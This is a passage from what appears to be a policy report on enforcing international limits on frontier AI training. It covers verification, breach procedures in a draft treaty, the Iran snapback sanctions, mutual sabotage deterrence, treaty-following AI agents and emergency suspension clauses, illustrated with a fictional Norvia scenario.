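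That answers the objection about trust, but not the one about capability. On the evidence so far, Sacks is right about several kinds of promise. Nobody can yet verify that a human makes every military decision, or rule out a hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips. But his claim goes too far for large declared data centres, where inspectors with access could already count the chips and confirm that a switched-off cluster stayed off. Checking what a working cluster computes is harder, though the Oxford report suggests it could become possible within a few years.

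The Cold War comparison also supports his critics more than he acknowledges. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Twenty-five years later, Soviet leaders let Americans live beside a missile factory. Verification had become easier partly because governments were willing to allow more inspection.

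Daley uses the 1963 dispute to show that politicians, as well as engineers, decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can treat every possible evasion as proof that verification is hopeless, and supporters can describe prototypes as if they were ready. Daley warns that demands for more certainty lead to more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying and can make a state offer less access.

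China also doubts American compliance. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Any equal agreement would bring foreign or international inspectors into American data centres, and Sacks's objection does not address whether Washington would let them in.

US and Chinese researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss oversight, technical proofs and monitoring infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets, but thinks it is naive to expect verification to remove politics. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent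 for testing such methods before governments agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the treaty banning them. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of joint testing, because the models and the methods of hiding them will change too quickly for a two-decade programme.

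## What could be done after a breach of an AI agreement?

The other parties could demand an explanation, send inspectors, and withhold chips, trade or shared benefits until the state complied. The United States or China could obstruct all of these steps, and some of the fastest would do serious damage if an accusation were false. The closest precedent for an automatic penalty is the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. They came back on schedule, but Russia and China refuse to recognise them, and inspectors still cannot enter most of Iran's nuclear sites. An agreement could instead allow a government in a real emergency a short suspension, with inspectors still in place.

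### From an alarm to a decision

The most detailed procedure so far for responding to a breach is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and any work towards superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. It would also create an agency to enforce these rules. The draft is presented as an illustration and acknowledges that it was written without much expertise in international law.

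Under the draft, a government that suspects a breach notifies the accused state and the agency. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agency's Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

The Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect. No member would have a veto. A majority could find that a state had violated the agreement and then require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

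Even five days is a long time under such a low limit, because 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days. A government that suspects a violation can save time by requesting an inspection immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide whether a violation took place.

| Step | Who acts | How an accused great power could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments | Give a vague answer on the last day |
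| Finding of fact | The agency's inspectors | Reject the proposed inspectors or keep them out |
| Decision | The Executive Council | Stay away with five other members, leaving too few for a vote |
| Response | Governments and companies | Threaten retaliation, or trade with states that ignore the decision |
| Return to compliance | The agency's inspectors | Refuse inspection until the penalties end |

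The draft's most obvious weakness is the right to reject inspectors. Both the accused and the accusing state must approve the team, so either could reject one proposed inspector after another. A list of inspectors that every party had approved in advance would prevent this.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with a smaller council, with the United States and China as its first members. Their membership reflects their power to make an agreement work, but either country could probably block a finding against itself unless the rules barred it from voting.

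Inspectors will often have reason for suspicion but no proof. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps: asking for clarification, investigating, using more intrusive checks to answer a narrow question, demanding a temporary pause of a computing cluster, or imposing part of a penalty. A pause is especially useful because it stops a possible violation while inspectors work, and because an innocent operator loses only time.

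Inspectors may also not know whether to blame a cloud company, its customer or the government. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies and host governments to report violations, which they can usually detect sooner than an international inspector can. A government that did not report a violation would then have to explain why.

The draft says when military action must stop, but not when sanctions end. A state that expects sanctions to continue even if it complies has little reason to do so.

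### What could the other parties withhold?

The main responses to a breach differ in how much they burden the states that use them, how fast they work, and how much they harm an innocent state.

| Tool | Cost to the enforcers | Speed | If the accusation is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of shared benefits | Low | Days | Users lose services for a while |
| Cut in chip supply | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Months | Lost orders, and a reason to build its own chips |
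| Trade or financial sanctions | High against a large economy | Months or years | Widespread harm to the public |
| Snapback | Same as the sanctions it restores | 30 days in Iran's case | Hard to reverse without a new vote |
| Forfeited deposit | Low | Days | Refundable with interest |
| Jointly held off-switch | Low, if the system is secure | Hours | Essential services may stop |
| Sabotage | Risk of war | Hours to months | Permanent damage, possibly deaths |

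*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a violator can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and suggests trade restrictions for AI violators too. A country that breaches an AI agreement could likewise lose access to foreign models or joint research. That would matter to a country without leading AI companies, but much less to the United States or China, which have their own.

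Chip supply gives the other parties more leverage. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt production if they had to. But a halt wouldn't affect chips already in use, so a state with 100,000 of them could finish a large training run before it felt any shortage.

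Cutting off chip supplies would also work better against China than against the United States. Micron is American, and the other three companies are based in South Korea and Taiwan, which rely heavily on American military support. China would have to retaliate by restricting its own exports, as it did over Nexperia.

Governments could act faster by disabling the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions revoking the licences that chips need to run, and making chips switch themselves off when they exceed a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any party could stop the others by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes it won't exist.

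Shared keys would also give each party a weapon. A hostile government could switch off another country's hospital systems over an unrelated dispute. The agreement could require several governments to act together, but then the accused state's allies could protect it by refusing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers security hardware that enforces rules directly and a simpler kind that only proves compliance. With the simpler kind, the other parties would probably respond to a violation by no longer complying themselves. That would make the world more dangerous for all parties, so the threat to do it is hard to believe.

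Each party could also leave a deposit with a neutral custodian and forfeit it after a confirmed breach of its own. As with advance funding for bank deposit guarantees, the money would be set aside before the crisis began. It would be hard to make the deposit large enough, because a state that expected a lasting lead in AI might give up almost any amount.

Damaging a violator's reputation is the response that demands least of the enforcing states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies how little countries lose by violating agreements as a gap, and proposes continuous public assessments of each country's compliance. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to keep an agreement if nobody could switch off their chips. But the value of a good reputation depends on continued gains from trade, which Finke considers uncertain between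 states with and without advanced AI. States that expect AI to make trading partners unnecessary will worry least about their reputation with them.

### Did automatic sanctions work against Iran?

Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Any permanent member could have vetoed new sanctions, so the Council's resolution 2231 required a vote to keep the old ones lifted. If a participant reported significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to vote to continue the relief, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). If it didn't, or if a permanent member vetoed the continuation, the sanctions returned automatically and no member could block them.

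Britain, France and Germany triggered this snapback in August 2025. On 19 September, a proposal to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed (AP, 2025). Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by four votes to nine, according to Massoud (2025) in *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*. The sanctions returned the next day. They included an arms embargo, a global asset freeze and a ban on uranium enrichment, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

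So the mechanism bypassed the veto, but it couldn't make Russia and China accept the result. They argued that the three European countries had no right to trigger it, and that all sanctions had ended for good on 18 October 2025. According to a document circulated by the UN (2025), the deal's dispute procedure also had to come first. A similar disagreement arose in 2020, when the United States claimed it could still trigger snapback after leaving the deal. The remaining parties rejected this, according to Crisis Group.

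The dispute has paralysed the committee that should oversee the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. It considered 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time Russia and China apparently wrote that they did not recognise the committee. They also appear to have blocked the committee's own report, a panel of eight experts and an update to the sanctions list.

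In September 2026 the committee still had no chair. Russia's ambassador said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National (2026). A US government editorial published by VOA accused Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in violation of the restored rules. Snapback had some effect, since most Council members say the sanctions are binding, but Iran can still deal with two of the world's most powerful states.

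Inspections did not recover either, although snapback was only one reason. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In September, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo to resume cooperation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three European countries offered to postpone snapback if Iran met its inspection duties, dealt with its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They said Iran had not engaged seriously, while Iran said it had made workable proposals.

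On 20 November 2025, the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran's foreign minister said the agreement had effectively stopped working once the Europeans tried to restore the sanctions, according to TASS's *Iran notifies IAEA of terminating cooperation agreement*. A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites.

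By November 2026, UN inspectors had access only to Iran's Bushehr power plant, and the UN nuclear agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) says Russia and China would probably block any new sanctions.

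Negotiators could still use snapback in an AI agreement. The United States might, for example, lift some chip export controls when China joined and have them return automatically after a breach. But a 30-day wait would be too long, since 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Negotiators would also have to specify exactly who can trigger snapback and whether consultation must come first, because Russia and China based their case on such questions.

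The Iranian sanctions also came back all at once, so the Europeans lost their strongest threat and Iran had less to gain from admitting inspectors. An AI agreement could restore penalties in stages and lift each one when inspectors regained access.

### The use of force and the right to leave

The draft treaty goes much further than sanctions. Its Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Unless the matter is urgent, a party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, but it doesn't need the Council's approval to act.

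The draft's safeguards require the attacker to explain publicly the purpose of its action and what would make it stop, to keep harm to civilians low, and to end the action once the threat is over. The agency's Council reviews each action afterwards, but this would do little for a wrongly accused state whose data centre had already been destroyed. The target also has to promise not to retaliate, and a nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise.

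The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would describe a training run as an armed attack. The general rules on countermeasures forbid force. The draft also claims a right to act against states that never joined, although a treaty can't take away the rights of outsiders.

A party may leave the treaty, after giving 12 months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Other parties could still attack it afterwards if they had evidence of dangerous work, so leaving would not restore its freedom to build advanced AI.

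Finke proposes a much easier exit, with four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond before the newcomer overtook them. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

The two proposals guard against different failures. Strict terms stop a state from withdrawing so that it can start racing, but they may also keep it from joining. Finke argues that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty, and recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for easing the limits. A dissatisfied government would then have a reason to wait for the limits to ease instead of violating them.

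### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten one another's AI projects with or without an agreement. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear permanent domination and try to sabotage the project. The leading country would expect this and hold back.

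In a later defence of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say states could make deterrence less volatile by agreeing on a ladder of increasingly serious sabotage, discussing red lines, allowing inspections and not fortifying their data centres. The clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. In their view, threats come first and help bring about an agreement.

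Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, such as a missile launch, whereas AI improves in small steps and a rival may not know which one should provoke an attack. Sabotage might also fail, or lead to war. The United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could reasonably decide that attacking an American data centre was too dangerous, in which case its threat to do so wouldn't deter anyone.

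Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison because MAIM is meant to stop a project in advance, not to punish an attack, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage may stop the project, but a government that can't identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to an AI race. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's nuclear arsenal, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. Attacking makes sense only if victory is worth more than

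V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, a state with a 90% chance of success would attack for any prize worth more than about 12. At a 10% chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. Hidden missiles keep the chance of success low, so both sides wait. But in the paper's AI race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't strike back, and waiting offers no protection. The conclusion depends on that assumption, which Wildeford and Delaney question. A rival might steal the winning model, or keep its nuclear weapons safe from attack.

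The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument and reply that threats of sabotage would still slow the project, and that ignoring them would reveal the state's intentions.

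Poor information is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that stability would require each side to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it. States could gain more time to react by reducing their own AI infrastructure, but that would amount to an arms control agreement.

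Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison is less favourable to MAIM than they suggest. The strikes damaged the sites, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Attacks on data centres might also leave the attacker knowing less about the surviving chips and copied models.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects easier to hide, but it might buy time for safety research. Other RAND work looks for stability without threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance. A country that expects to survive a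 rival's success has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres on uncertain evidence.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could also try to prevent some breaches by building the rules into their own AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse a minister's order to launch a cyberattack that the treaty forbids. Other governments might then not need to monitor each state's use of its agents as intrusively.

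The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work. The paper also favours holding a state legally responsible for what its agents do, so that a government can't blame the software. It says both the technical and the legal obstacles remain.

A determined government could use a different agent. Its partners would need proof that every important system, including secret military ones, was running the approved model, which would bring back much of the monitoring problem. Human engineers could also start a forbidden training run themselves. The method is therefore better at preventing careless or unauthorized violations than those a government's leaders deliberately order.

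Emergencies would be especially difficult. If a treaty allowed a state to suspend a limit during an attack, the agent would have to know whether an attack was happening. Otherwise, it might refuse a lawful order or obey an order based on false reports. Waiting for a signed notice from a treaty body would be safer, but a government under attack might not want to wait.

### Clauses for a national emergency

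An agreement could set rules for emergencies, as the escape clauses in trade treaties do. Six clauses would address problems that arose in earlier crises, but each would also give governments a reason not to join.

The agreement could define an emergency narrowly, as an armed attack or a cyberattack that has disabled essential services. This would exclude ordinary competition. But the emergency that governments fear most may be that a rival outside the agreement is about to overtake them. Excluding that case could drive away the leading states, while including it would let them suspend the limits whenever the race grew close. A separate procedure for revising the limits would handle it better.

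An agreement could require a state that suspends a limit to say within 24 hours which one and why. The American order of June 2026 gave Anthropic no details of the alleged threat. Disclosure could show attackers what had worked, so the state might give the sensitive facts only to reviewers.

The suspension could have **an end date**, lapsing after 30 days unless the parties voted to extend it. As with snapback, no single state could use a veto to prolong it. A real emergency might last longer than 30 days, though, and temporary measures tend to become permanent. Iceland kept its capital controls for more than eight years. A model trained during the suspension would also still exist after it ended, so the clause would have to require the state to seal or delete the model.

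Independent experts could review the evidence within a week. But powerful states dislike letting outsiders judge their security, and a state can keep a ruling from taking effect, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization. The suspension should therefore end automatically if the reviewers can't meet.

**Continued inspection.** Inspectors would stay at the largest data centres unless the state switched the clusters off under seal, as described earlier. A government at war might refuse both options, and the inspectors might not be safe.

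**Equal access to protective AI.** A state that used AI to defend its hospitals and power stations would have to offer comparable protection to foreign ones. When the United States began to restore access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. Vetting foreign users takes time, however, and a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers exploit them. A state could also meet an equal-treatment rule by sharing nothing with anyone, so the clause would need to set a minimum, such as prompt warnings about serious flaws.

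A government might reject the whole package because it would limit its freedom when it valued that freedom most. If negotiators had to drop some of the measures, they should probably keep notice, the end date and inspection. Other states could then at least see what was happening and know when it was supposed to stop.

### If Norvia suspended its limit

Suppose Norvia, the fictional country from earlier, belongs to an agreement that caps training runs at 10^26 operations and contains all six clauses. A cyberattack shuts down its electricity grid and several hospitals. The government blames a group in neighbouring Sudria and announces that it will train a model using twice the permitted number of operations to find and repair flaws in its networks. The training run would take about 58 days on Norvia's 100,000 declared chips.

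The attack meets the definition because essential services have failed. Norvia sends its notice within a day and gives the technical details only to the reviewers. Inspectors remain at its data centres and confirm when the run begins.

The reviewers report after seven days, when the run is about 12% complete. They agree there is an emergency but find that existing models can do most of the repair work and that the new one would be finished too late to help restore power. They approve extra computing for the existing models and tell Norvia to stop the run. They don't have to decide who carried out the attack, and settling that could take months.

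Norvia might refuse to stop, and the reviewers couldn't force it to. But the other parties would still have 51 days before the model was finished. They could demand a pause, take Norvia's deposit and withhold new chips, based on a finding by people who had seen the evidence. If Norvia had expelled the inspectors and given no reasons, its neighbours might have spent much of that time arguing about whether there was a training run.

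Meanwhile, one of Norvia's existing models finds a flaw in software that Sudrian hospitals also use. Norvia doesn't want to give Sudria access to the model, since the attackers may be there, but it can share the repair. Hospitals in both countries should receive the repair on the same day. If Norvia's hospitals got it first, attackers could study it to discover the flaw and exploit it in Sudrian hospitals.
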